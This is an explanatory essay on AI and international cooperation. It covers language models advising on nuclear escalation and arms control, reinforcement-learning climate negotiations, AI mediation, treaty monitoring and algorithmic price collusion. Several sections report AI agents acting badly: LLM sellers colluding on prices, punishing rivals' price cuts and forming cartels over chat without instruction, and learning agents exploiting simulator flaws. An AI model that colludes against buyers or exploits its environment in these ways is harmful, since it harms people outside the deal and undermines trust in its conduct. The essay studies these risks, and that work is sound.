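Models often gave different answers to identical questions. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. If a model gave its usual answer 85% of the time on every prompt, all five answers would match about 44% of the time (0.85⁵), so the figure is compatible with a fairly strong preference. But on 24% of escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42% of prompts. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was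 the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

The share of nuclear answers depended heavily on which country a model was advising. Averaged across the models, it was 10% for the United States, 12% for China, 17% for Russia and 31% for North Korea. GLM's share rose from 13% for the United States to 55% for North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share less, by at most 8 percentage points.

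Jensen and colleagues do not call these differences bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But a model that relies on a country's public doctrine may take its threats too literally. Panda and Reddie note that governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on rivals believing their threats.

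### Would the models join an arms control agreement?

On average, the eight models declined to cooperate in 54% of arms control answers. Restraint in a crisis did not predict cooperation. Gemini chose not to escalate more often than any other model but declined arms control 69% of the time. Claude, one of the less forceful models in a crisis, declined arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

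The models' advice again depended on the country. They advised the United States to decline in 60% of answers, China in 63%, Russia in 65% and North Korea in 82%. Some of this difference may be sensible, because a state with few warheads has more to fear from inspections that reveal where they are. Non-nuclear states are harder to compare because they did not all face the same scenarios. Every model always advised South Korea to decline, for instance, while the average for Japan was 32%.

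If several governments relied on AI advice, their choice of model could greatly affect whether they cooperated. GLM recommended cooperation in 23% of its answers for the United States, 8% for China and 5% for Russia. If all three governments faced the same decisions and followed GLM's advice, they would all cooperate in at most 5% of cases. With GPT-5.2, the limit would be 49%.

These figures do not show that the models oppose arms control, because the scenarios offered only two choices and left out conditional cooperation, the kind of answer negotiators most often need. Conditional cooperation is also how players sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The sample covered only three arms control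 scenarios, so it's unclear how often models would give this answer across all 25.

Some scenarios also omit facts that would be decisive for a real government. In one, Russia must decide whether to join a treaty banning nuclear tests. The prompt describes how tests harm health and wildlife, and how joining would set back Russia's weapons programme and might give its rivals an advantage. It does not mention whether those rivals will join or how anyone would detect a secret test. Every arms control prompt also includes an extra sentence about officials' views, and there is no version without it, so its effect on the answers is unknown.

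The order of the options also affected the answers. Llama chose the second option in 65% of arms control answers, rather than the expected 50% or so. Jensen and colleagues do not consider this a major concern. They shuffled the options, so the bias should not have favoured either answer. But it does pull a model's results towards an even split, which may partly explain why Llama was almost equally divided between cooperating and declining.

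### Advising and deciding

Payne's models played the leaders of their countries, while Jensen and colleagues told their models to act as advisers. Neither study included a person who could question or reject the model's choice. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scale AI also says in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

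The danger from an AI adviser therefore depends on how often leaders would follow it, which none of these studies measured. Leaders may question its advice less when time is short. Jacobs reports that Tong Zhao, a security researcher at Princeton University, said military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when they have very little time to decide.

Unstable answers create a different problem, even when there is plenty of time. An official who already favours a nuclear threat could keep asking a model until it recommended one, then present that answer as independent advice. A government could guard against this by asking every question many times and showing its leaders all the answers. They would know the model was inconsistent, but they would still have to judge which answer was right.

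## Can AI help governments reach and keep agreements?

A language model that gives unstable advice about nuclear threats might still be useful for narrower work, such as finding loopholes in a draft treaty. In 2020 Dafoe and colleagues could only predict that AI research would make states better at cooperating. Researchers have since built tools for designing agreements, helping people negotiate and detecting violations. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, thinks the most promising route for such research is helping humans cooperate, but a tool helps only if it addresses whatever is preventing an agreement.

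### Climate negotiations between learning agents

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) presents RICE-N, a computer model of the world's economy and climate in which each region is an AI agent. RICE-N adapts RICE, an older model by William Nordhaus that works out all the regions' policies in one calculation. In RICE-N, the agents instead learn their own policies by trial and error in a shared world, a method called multi-agent reinforcement learning.

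Each step of the model covers five years. The regions first negotiate, and then each decides how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to import and what tariffs to charge. Emissions raise the temperature, which reduces output. Each region's agent tries to maximize the value of consumption per person in its own region, so it has the usual incentive to leave emissions cuts to other regions.

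Rawat (2026) explains the model's two negotiating procedures in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*:

- In Bilateral Negotiation, each region tells every other region what cut it promises and what cut it wants in return. A region that accepts several proposals has to make the largest cut among them.
- In the Basic Club, a region proposes a rate of emission cuts, and the regions that accept it form a club with that rate as a minimum. Regions outside the club pay a tariff that rises with the gap between their own rate and the club's.

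Zhang and colleagues found that, compared with no negotiation, both procedures significantly reduced warming, lowered output only slightly and spread the burden more evenly. According to Rawat, a club with border tariffs sustained itself in the configurations tested. That result is more encouraging than the coalition model, in which only three countries join, but that model has no tariffs.

The team that designed the Basic Club for a competition published temperatures for an early version. Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023) report these results in *AI4GCC*:

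| Rules | Warming over 100 years |
|---|---|
| No negotiation | 4.43°C |
| Club whose members have to keep their commitments | 2.09°C |
| Club whose members may break them | 3.20°C |

The club avoided 2.34°C of warming when its members could not break their commitments, and 1.23°C when they could. Nearly half the benefit therefore depended on a guarantee of compliance, which real treaties lack.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023), much the same team, describe two serious flaws in the model. First, the software enforced agreements by blocking any action that would break them. This made the bilateral procedure look good even when the agents had learned almost nothing, and it performed better after one round of training than after extensive training. Random behaviour produced ambitious climate policy because each region had to honour the most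 demanding proposal it accepted. If a region accepts 13 proposals at random, each equally likely to be at any of ten levels, the chance that at least one is at the highest level is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%.

The second flaw was that tariffs did not hurt the regions they targeted. When all the other regions imposed the maximum tariff on one region, its reward did not change significantly. In a separate test, the regions imposing tariffs lost between 0.02% and 6.5% of their reward. Cutting off all trade made every region better off. The regions had no means of punishing each other, so the model could not show whether the threat of punishment keeps a club together.

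Two of the critics, Wozny and Erman Acar, later co-wrote the 2025 paper. A simulated club is evidence about real clubs only if its tariffs are costly to outsiders and its members can cheat.

### How large should a penalty be?

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, October 2026) lets agents break their promises and varies how much they lose by doing so. It simulates four identical countries over 70 policy years, from 2016 to 2085. Each year, the agents propose agreements to each other, accept or reject the ones they receive, and then choose their climate policies.

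A policy consists of an effort level of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of clean energy, methane and land use, plus spending on protection against climate damage. The agreements cover only methane. Each proposal contains a promise and a request, and an agent that accepts several proposals is committed to the highest level among them. If its effort falls short, it receives a fixed penalty. Damage rises with the fourth power of warming, so doubling the warming multiplies the damage by 16.

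The table shows the results for a medium level of climate damage, with three training runs for each penalty. The score adds up the four countries' climate damage and policy costs, so a score closer to zero is better. Four countries that made equal efforts would score −87.1.

| Penalty | Combined score | Peak warming | Highest average commitment by any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | 1.54–1.56°C | – |
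| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 1.47–1.48°C | 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 1.47°C | 0.83 |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 1.47–1.48°C | 0.32 |

Starting from equal efforts, a country that cuts its effort improves its score from −21.78 to −21.69 and lowers each of the others' to −21.87. Promises without penalties did little to stop this free-riding. With a low penalty, agents broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments, and with a medium one they broke none. A high penalty made them reluctant to promise much.

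Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that strict enforcement can discourage ambition. Their temperature results make this less worrying, because peak warming was almost the same under the high penalty as under the medium one, even though at least one agent accepted no agreements. The agents' promises were a poor predictor of their actions. The lower combined scores under the high penalty are better evidence of a downside, but three runs are too few to estimate its size.

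### From simulated regions to real governments

The most important difference is that the software collects the penalty, while governments would have to impose it on each other. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues point out that the Paris Agreement relies on transparency, reputation and reciprocity instead of penalties. Their experiment therefore shows what a penalty would achieve if governments could impose it.

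Real countries also differ from one another, unlike the four identical agents. According to the Harvard-China Project's *Carbon-Pricing Clubs Could Cut Global Emissions* (2026), a carbon-pricing club that included China and India would cut global emissions by 13.5% by 2040. It would cost China 1.4% of its GDP and the European Union 0.04%. A penalty just large enough to keep the European Union in would be far too small to keep China in, and the members would have to negotiate compensation before they could discuss carbon.

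The agents also learn differently from governments, by replaying the same century many times. Renting and colleagues trained one set of agents for 100,000 episodes, each covering the model's whole timespan. Governments get one attempt, with ministers who leave office after a few years, so they may never reach the behaviour the agents settle on.

Modellers can also unintentionally exclude the cooperation problem from their models. JUSTICE, a 57-region model that Rawat describes, gives all its regions a single shared reward, so none has any reason to free-ride. It can show which combinations of growth and warming are possible, but it provides little evidence about whether rival governments would choose them.

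Better climate science improves only part of such a model. Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues (2025) worked with the European Environment Agency to build the environment that the October 2026 study extends. In *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a neural network on 20,000 emission pathways until it closely matched an established climate model while running about 1,000 times faster per step. Researchers had a reliable climate model to copy, but they have no comparable model of how the Chinese or American government will respond to a tariff.

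*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) notes that agents' solutions can only be as valid as the simulator. It adds that recognising a bad path may be easier than confirming a good one. This suggests using these models for the modest but realistic task of finding loopholes in draft agreements. If agents learn to join a club, benefit from its low tariffs and skip the promised cuts, negotiators can close the loophole before signing.

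This work needs people who study cooperation. A general-purpose language model could write much of the code, but somebody has to decide which incentives to include and test whether the agents exploit the software, as they did in an early version of RICE-N. Even a better design does little about the cost of the tariffs, the main obstacle to climate clubs.

### AI as a mediator

In the best-known experiment on AI mediation, Google DeepMind researchers tested a system called the "Habermas Machine" in 2024. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the draft with the best predicted support, the members criticise it, and the system writes a revised version.

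Participants preferred the AI's statements to ones written by people in 56% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference. They found the AI's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position. Disagreement fell in the groups that used the AI but not in discussions without a mediator, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. A citizens' assembly chosen to reflect the country's population produced similar results. However, the AI was no better than people at including the minority's position.

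*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), written partly by members of the original team, considers how such systems might ease a conflict between three democratic goals: involving many people, letting them deliberate properly and giving each an equal say. An AI mediator can read thousands of opinions, which a human chair cannot.

The participants in these experiments gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, but a minister who endorses a text may have to close a coal mine or dismantle missiles. In the pandemic talks, for example, a clearer statement of the majority's view would not make the European Union accept binding contracts with manufacturers. This kind of mediator could help most with the many clauses where the parties' interests are close and the difficulty is the wording.

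Mediation also has a theoretical limit, which Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. Suppose one government could pay another to close some coal plants. Closing them would cost the second government between 0 and 100 and be worth between 0 and 100 to the first, and each government knows only its own figure. If every amount is equally likely, a worthwhile deal exists half the time. But the first government gains by understating the benefit, and the second gains by overstating the cost. If taking part is voluntary and no outsider adds money, no mediator can secure every worthwhile deal.

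The best possible mediator in this example approves a deal only when the benefit exceeds the cost by at least 25. Such deals occur 28% of the time and achieve 84% of the possible gain. A more intelligent mediator could improve on this by checking the governments' answers, for instance by examining the coal plants' accounts and keeping them confidential, but not by asking better questions. Both governments would then have to trust whoever built the mediator, which would be difficult if the builder were a company based in one of their countries.

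### Rehearsing with artificial negotiators

Governments could also use language models to play the other parties in practice negotiations. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) tested whether the models are suitable for this by having five agents bargain over a regulation for up to 15 turns. Two of the three scenarios concerned limits on banks' trading, and the third concerned electricity cuts in an emergency. A public authority would decide any issue the agents did not settle.

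Without structured notes, the agents reached agreement in 1 of 315 negotiations. With the models' reasoning modes turned on, they reached agreement in none of 135, although some of the failures looked more lifelike. In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek V3.2's agents varied their moves and softened their positions in 93% of negotiations but never reached a deal.

The outcome changed when the agents kept short notes on their own concessions, the other parties' concessions and the issues still open. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite then agreed in 43 of 45 negotiations, DeepSeek in 41 and GPT-4.1 in 32. Giving the agents the same notes ready-made had no effect, so writing them seems to have mattered.

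Neither version behaves much like people. Real American negotiations of this type reach full consensus about a third of the time, while the models almost never agreed without notes and agreed most of the time with them. The comparison is rough, because the scenarios are invented and Andric also counts compromises short of consensus as agreement. Still, a foreign ministry that rehearsed with these agents could easily conclude that a deal was hopeless or nearly certain because of how somebody had set up the agents' memory.

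Understanding the other side better may not be enough to improve the bargaining either. Andric cites Cosentino and colleagues (2026), who found that language models could model their counterparts accurately but did not get better deals as a result.

The clearest uses of AI in real diplomacy have been in consultation. In June 2020 the United Nations envoy for Yemen held an online discussion with more than 500 Yemenis about ending the war, using software that sorted their written answers as they arrived. This gave the envoy a quick picture of what ordinary people wanted, but the warring parties still had to bargain. General-purpose language models can now sort answers like this, as well as translate and draft text, without any research aimed at cooperation. Such research has more to add where the mediator must handle secrets or resist manipulation by one of the parties.

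### Catching violations

AI's most direct effect on whether a treaty can last is through monitoring. It can raise the detection rate in the formula for arms treaties by searching the satellite and sensor data that human analysts don't have time to examine. Suppose inspectors catch 20% of cheating each year and software searching satellite images independently catches 30%. Together they catch 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%. That would be enough for a treaty that needs 39% but far too little for one that needs 94%.

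Using AI to analyse images mostly saves time. Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri reported in 2017 that a neural network cut the time needed to search about 90,000 square kilometres of China for anti-aircraft missile sites from 60 hours to 42 minutes, with the same accuracy of about 90%. An agency could therefore repeat the search every week, leaving a state less time to build something unnoticed. But it is much easier to see launchers and buildings in images than to tell how many warheads are inside.

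Software can detect underground nuclear tests by comparing ground vibrations recorded at many seismic stations and looking for patterns typical of an explosion. Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory found in 2025 that an advanced detector could identify a buried explosion of 1.7 tons, thousands of times smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, 97% of the time. The rate fell to 37% when an earthquake within about 250 kilometres and 100 seconds of the explosion masked its signal. For a state planning one test a year, a 37% chance of detection would be enough if deterrence required 11%, but not if it required 39%. A state that wanted to hide a test this way would also have to keep the bomb in place until an earthquake happened, because it could not schedule one.

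A sensitive detector also raises false alarms. Suppose it examines 10,000 small tremors a year, wrongly flags one in a thousand, and catches 97% of real tests. If there is one real test a year, it will raise about ten false alarms for each true one. Governments would need a way to check alarms, such as visiting the site. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows such visits only once it is in force, which can't happen until several more states ratify it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, long after the treaty's monitoring network had detected North Korea's tests. Its stated reason was to match the United States, which had never ratified the treaty, and better detection would not have changed that.

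Climate monitoring has improved quickly for methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that often escapes from oil and gas sites, coal mines and landfills. Schuit and colleagues (2023), led from the Dutch space research institute SRON, trained machine learning models to recognise methane plumes in data from a European satellite, which helped them find 2,974 large plumes in the data for 2021. Governments had previously relied mostly on estimates based on the number of wells and typical leak rates, which can miss a broken valve.

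Detecting a leak does not ensure that anyone fixes it. The UN Environment Programme sends satellite alerts about large methane leaks to governments and companies, and it reported in 2025 that the share of alerts receiving a response had risen from 1% to 12%. If a treaty punished detected violations at that rate, a cheater would face only a 12% chance of punishment even if every violation were detected, which is barely above the lowest threshold in the earlier arms control example. Replying to an alert is also a much weaker step than punishing a violation.

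Monitoring addresses a secondary problem in climate policy as a whole. Countries that pledge too little under the Paris Agreement do so openly, and without a binding limit there is no violation for satellites to detect. Monitoring would matter more in a climate club, whose members need to know which countries qualify for the lower tariff. In nuclear arms control, monitoring could make a future cap safer to sign, but it does not settle whether China should accept a lower limit than the United States.

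Most of this monitoring needs only ordinary machine vision and signal processing, which have commercial demand regardless of any research on cooperation. A tool that both sides have to accept needs more than that, because a state is unlikely to admit a violation on the basis of its rival's secret software. The two states could instead share the raw data, analyze it separately and agree beforehand on which results would trigger an inspection. Where the raw data would expose too much, they would need something closer to the INF Treaty's missile sensor. Designing that for warheads or AI chips takes cryptographers, weapons specialists and people who understand why each government fears inspection.

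## Could better cooperation do harm?

Most of the tools described so far would serve agreements that benefit nearly everyone, such as a limit on methane or a ban on nuclear tests. The same tools could also help sellers fix prices or allies threaten a neighbour. This casts doubt on the earlier premise that better cooperation does more good than harm. Dafoe and colleagues give three reasons why it might not.

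### Exclusion, coercion and rivalry

Cooperation benefits those who cooperate but may harm others. Cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on hidden websites, for example, help criminals deal with each other. A country that becomes more united may become more dangerous to its rivals. Collusion can harm outsiders by suppressing useful competition, as when bidders at an auction agree to keep their bids low.

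Many of the skills that help agents cooperate also help them coerce others through threats or force. A negotiator who understands what the other side needs also learns where it is weak. An agent that can make its promises believable can often make its threats believable too. One that knows what makes a message seem honest can lie more convincingly.

Cooperation also often depends on punishment and rivalry. People keep contracts partly because they face a penalty for breaking them, and countries stay in a climate club partly because outsiders face a tariff. People have also learned to work together by competing against other groups, so developers who want to teach AI agents teamwork may have to train them in contests. Removing every coercive skill from an agent could therefore remove some of its ability to cooperate.

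### When do the gains outweigh the losses?

Dafoe and colleagues still hypothesise that large, widely shared gains in cooperative competence tend to be good overall. They argue that the direct benefits will often exceed the side effects, that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, and that larger cooperative groups have historically had the advantage.

The harm to people outside the group can outweigh a deal's direct benefits if there are many outsiders or each loses a lot. Suppose a deal makes each insider gain 1 and each outsider lose 3. Among 100 people, a deal with 80 insiders produces a net gain of 80 − 60 = 20, while a deal with 70 insiders produces a net loss of 90 − 70 = 20. The total gain exceeds the total loss only if insiders make up more than 75% of the people affected. Insiders gain either way, so self-interest gives them no reason to reject the harmful deals.

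Sharing the skill widely helps because the same person can be an insider in one deal and an outsider in another. If each deal gives insiders a gain of 1 and outsiders a loss of 3, someone inside four deals and outside one gains 1 overall, but someone inside three and outside two loses 3. Dafoe compares cooperation with trade in his 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*. Two partners who start trading may drop their previous partners, but he thinks global trade eventually benefits virtually everyone. The comparison is less reassuring where outsiders have nobody else to deal with.

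Preventing nuclear war passes the test easily, because almost everyone is an insider. Limiting climate change probably does too, although coal and oil producers would lose. General cooperative skill is harder to judge, since the researchers who develop it cannot restrict its use to problems like these.

### Do gains in coercion cancel out?

Dafoe and colleagues expect that if two parties both get better at coercion, neither will gain much advantage, just as neither of two chess players becomes much more likely to win when both train. They expect this at least when coercion only moves wealth from one party to another. They expect deterrence to limit the use of destructive abilities, and point out that destruction has not increased since nuclear weapons were introduced.

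The absence of nuclear war between nuclear-armed rivals in the 77 years since the first Soviet test is weak evidence for this. The table shows how likely that record would be at three constant levels of yearly risk.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

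The record makes a yearly nuclear war risk of 5% unlikely, but a record like this is only about twice as likely if the risk is 0.1% as if it is 1%. If a nuclear war would kill five billion people, as the estimate quoted earlier suggests for an American-Russian war, a yearly risk of 0.1% means an average of five million deaths a year, and a risk of 1% means 50 million. Deterrence would have to prevent as many deaths from conventional wars to offset these. It may well have prevented some large wars, but decades of peace cannot show that it was worth the risk.

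Gains in coercive skill also fail to cancel out when one side improves first. Brown and MacKay's *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025) models two sellers. One has software that reacts quickly to its rival's price, following a rule that the seller seldom changes. The rival cares only about its current profit, so ordinary collusion is impossible. But the fast seller can threaten to undercut any low price before the rival has time to respond, so the rival earns more by keeping its price high. The fast seller can make more than its share of a cartel's profits, and buyers can end up worse off than under a cartel. In the paper's simulations, a rival that learned from experience how to set its prices soon ended up in the same position.

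In this model the threat depends on the difference in speed, so giving the rival equally fast software would weaken the threat. But AI systems may spread unevenly between companies and between states, and victims may suffer for a long time before they catch up. Buyers also can't recover their losses by becoming better at coercion themselves.

### Does history favour cooperation?

Single cells have combined into animals, and tribes have given way to cities and states. Dafoe and colleagues take this as a sign that larger cooperative groups outdo smaller, parasitic ones, and that better cooperation will probably favour more inclusive groups.

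Larger groups may win because they are stronger, so their success does not show that their members live better. Dafoe himself said in the interview that the health and welfare of the median person probably fell between the agricultural revolution and the Industrial Revolution. Farming allowed much larger societies, but it also brought inequality and warfare. Even if the long-run trend is good, most people may have been worse off for thousands of years. History therefore better supports the prediction that cooperative groups will spread than the claim that their spread will be good for people.

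### Price collusion by algorithms

The best evidence of harm to outsiders comes from markets, where researchers can measure what buyers lose. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that simple learning algorithms consistently came to charge high prices without communicating. The algorithms punished price cuts for a while and then gradually returned to the high price.

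There is similar evidence from real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that the German petrol stations mentioned earlier raised their margins in two-seller markets, while stations without local competitors did not change their prices. This suggests that the pricing software weakened competition instead of simply finding better prices. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that algorithmic pricing cost American renters an average of $70 a month in 2023, or $3.8 billion in total, according to *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026). Rent software that lets landlords share information about their rents can raise prices even if the algorithm has no skill at cooperation.

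Language models can set prices above the competitive level without special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers over 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of its rival being a machine. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions, and prices rose above the competitive level under both.

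In this experiment, the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more by changing only its own price, was 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would have charged 1.92. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79. Under the experiment's demand formula, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price would earn the two sellers together about 23 more per period and cost buyers about 39. The cooperation would therefore be a loss overall, even though both sellers would want it.

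Small changes in wording had large effects. GPT-4 charged more when told not to undermine profitability than when told that a lower price usually sells more. The experimenters also went back to earlier points in completed runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more, so trying to avoid a price war was at least one cause of the high prices.

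### Is it collusion or error?

A high price does not prove that anyone is enforcing it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied markets partway through a run, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period, and compared the rival's next price with its price in the original market. A rival that only maximises its current profit would match about 37% of the cut. A rival that matches much more than that is punishing the seller, whatever its reasons.

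Of the nine language models and settings that Tran and Yu tested on pricing without training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It matched the full cut, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs, and its average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level. In Fish and colleagues' runs, the same model earned about 1.22 times the competitive profit. The results do not clearly conflict, because Tran and Yu's runs were shorter and prices in two of them were still falling at the end.

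Other high prices came from mistakes rather than skilful cooperation. An untrained version of the small model Qwen3-0.6B priced so far above the monopoly level that it earned only 13% of the competitive profit. Buyers lose in that case too, but better models might reduce this harm.

Training can also turn a useful skill into a harmful one. When Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B against a seller that often undercut it, the model learned tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move), a well-known way to sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of the trained model sustained a cartel this way in four of nine training runs, though only narrowly in two of them. Enforcement was also weak, since a seller could still gain from price cuts of up to 5%.

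Collusion between language models is easier to break in a laboratory than these results might suggest. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers in a similar market and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level. Most of the agents used the open model DeepSeek-R1, and "patient" agents were told to value long-run profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
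|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and a simple learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| One larger model and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Using models of different sizes did not protect buyers, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller did not protect them either, but with five sellers, prices came close to the competitive level.

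The way a company sets up its agent also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which all buyers go to the cheapest seller. In that market, most standard learning algorithms eventually priced near cost. Language models kept prices high when they chose a price every period and saw the full history of their rival's prices. Two language models competed prices down towards cost when they instead chose a range of prices every 25 periods and saw a summary of their own profits. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

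These studies show that AI agents can harm people outside the group in a market with few sellers. It is less clear whether better cooperative skill makes the harm worse, since some high prices come from bad reasoning and others from the rules of the deployment. The most worrying evidence is that GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, because a cartel needs that skill.

### Cascades and people left out

Better cooperation might also make the world more fragile. In a post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues describe the criticism that cooperation connects agents more closely, so that failures spread faster and extreme events become more severe. Suppose an agent that fails has a 10% chance of bringing down each agent that depends on it. If every agent has five dependents, one failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 failures, including the first. With nine dependents,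 the average rises to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and with more than ten, one failure could spread through most of the network.

This criticism challenges one of the main reasons Hendrycks and colleagues give for the research. They hope many cooperative AI systems could together restrain one that seeks power, but close connections may let the most extreme agents dominate the rest. The post does not test how strong this effect is. Cooperation can also slow a cascade, for example when stock exchanges agree on rules for halting trade, and connections allow countries to share vaccines as well as viruses. Designers could therefore limit how much each agent depends on others without giving up cooperation.

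Dafoe also worries that AI systems may learn to cooperate much better with each other than with people. They could negotiate at machine speed in their own vocabulary, and people might lose their place as trading partners and decision-makers. His interviewer, Wiblin, had mentioned factory farming, in which people cooperate very effectively at the expense of animals that cannot bargain. Dafoe called it a possible cautionary tale for humans.

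The market experiments are only a distant parallel. In Keppo and colleagues' study, language models coordinated much better with each other than with a simple learning algorithm, which could not interpret their signals. People can understand language models far better than that algorithm could. If the agents are well aligned, their owners would also receive the gains, and people without a capable agent would be left out. If the agents pursue goals of their own, everyone could be left out, including the owners.

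### What would make cooperation safer?

Dafoe and colleagues look for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. They tentatively favour multilateral commitments, such as contracts, over unilateral ones. Brown and MacKay's model supports the concern about unilateral commitment, because in it one seller forces its rule on another without consent. But a contract protects only the people who sign it, and a price-fixing agreement is multilateral too. The automatic contracts in *CoopEval* increased cooperation considerably, but the experiment did not measure effects on outsiders.

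They also favour communication that makes honesty easier than deception, such as trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that verifies observations, and norms against lying. They suggest that even ordinary talk might help cooperation more than it helps coercion, because a listener who does not benefit can ignore it. But buyers cannot protect themselves by ignoring what sellers tell each other, and honesty can help sellers form a cartel because they need to trust each other's promises not to undercut. The LessWrong post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports that models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels and set minimum prices without being told to collude.

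Communication does not always produce a working cartel. When Tran and Yu let traders running Qwen3-8B send one message per period, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together, but no trader threatened or punished another. Preventing communication is not a reliable safeguard either. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that language models running firms have divided markets between them without exchanging messages.

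Hendrycks and colleagues would rather give AI systems dispositions that help cooperation but not collusion. A tendency to help strangers is one example, because a cartel depends on loyalty within a closed group. Honesty and openness towards outsiders would also make secret deals harder. These dispositions are promising because they lead an agent to consider those outside the group.

The closest tests so far use instructions instead of trained dispositions. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the profit-focused instructions, prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Subtracting expected damages for overcharging from sellers' payoffs brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding an active third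 seller that behaved randomly worked best. Keppo and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, but an owner who profits from high prices has little reason to give such instructions.

An AI agent should not refuse all coordination between competitors, because some of it benefits outsiders. In Gan's model of the AI race, for example, a common rule that slows all the rival companies greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe. An agent that refused to discuss such a rule because it limits competition would harm the outsiders it was meant to protect. The agent would need to work out who outside the agreement gains or loses, which is much harder to train or check than a ban on discussing prices.

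Within a country, courts can award damages and regulators can keep markets open to new competitors. When states cooperate in ways that harm other states, usually no court can make them pay damages. The excluded countries' best protection may be to join the negotiations, but including them makes agreement harder to reach.

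## Should cooperation research rank with alignment in AI safety?

Research on cooperation competes with research on alignment for the limited time and money of people who work on AI safety. In 2020 and 2021, Andrew Critch, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Paul Christiano argued in public about how to divide the effort. Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now leads the Alignment Research Center. Both were mainly concerned with existential risks, which Critch defines as risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral importance.

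### Failures that no single AI causes

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes 29 research directions that might make extinction less likely. Twelve involve one person and one AI system, which is the vertical coordination that alignment research studies. The other 17 involve several people, several AI systems or both. Critch and Krueger discuss each direction's possible harmful side effects and say they are not arguing for any order of priority.

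Critch did set priorities that November, in the post *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He argued that aligning one AI system with one person is a good first step but will not keep humanity safe. The following March, he illustrated the point with several stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The main one is about a "Production Web" of automated companies.

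The scenario begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Rival software companies turn it into management assistants, and managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with each other in materials, construction, utilities and robot-made goods. One of them develops software that can upgrade the management assistants. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

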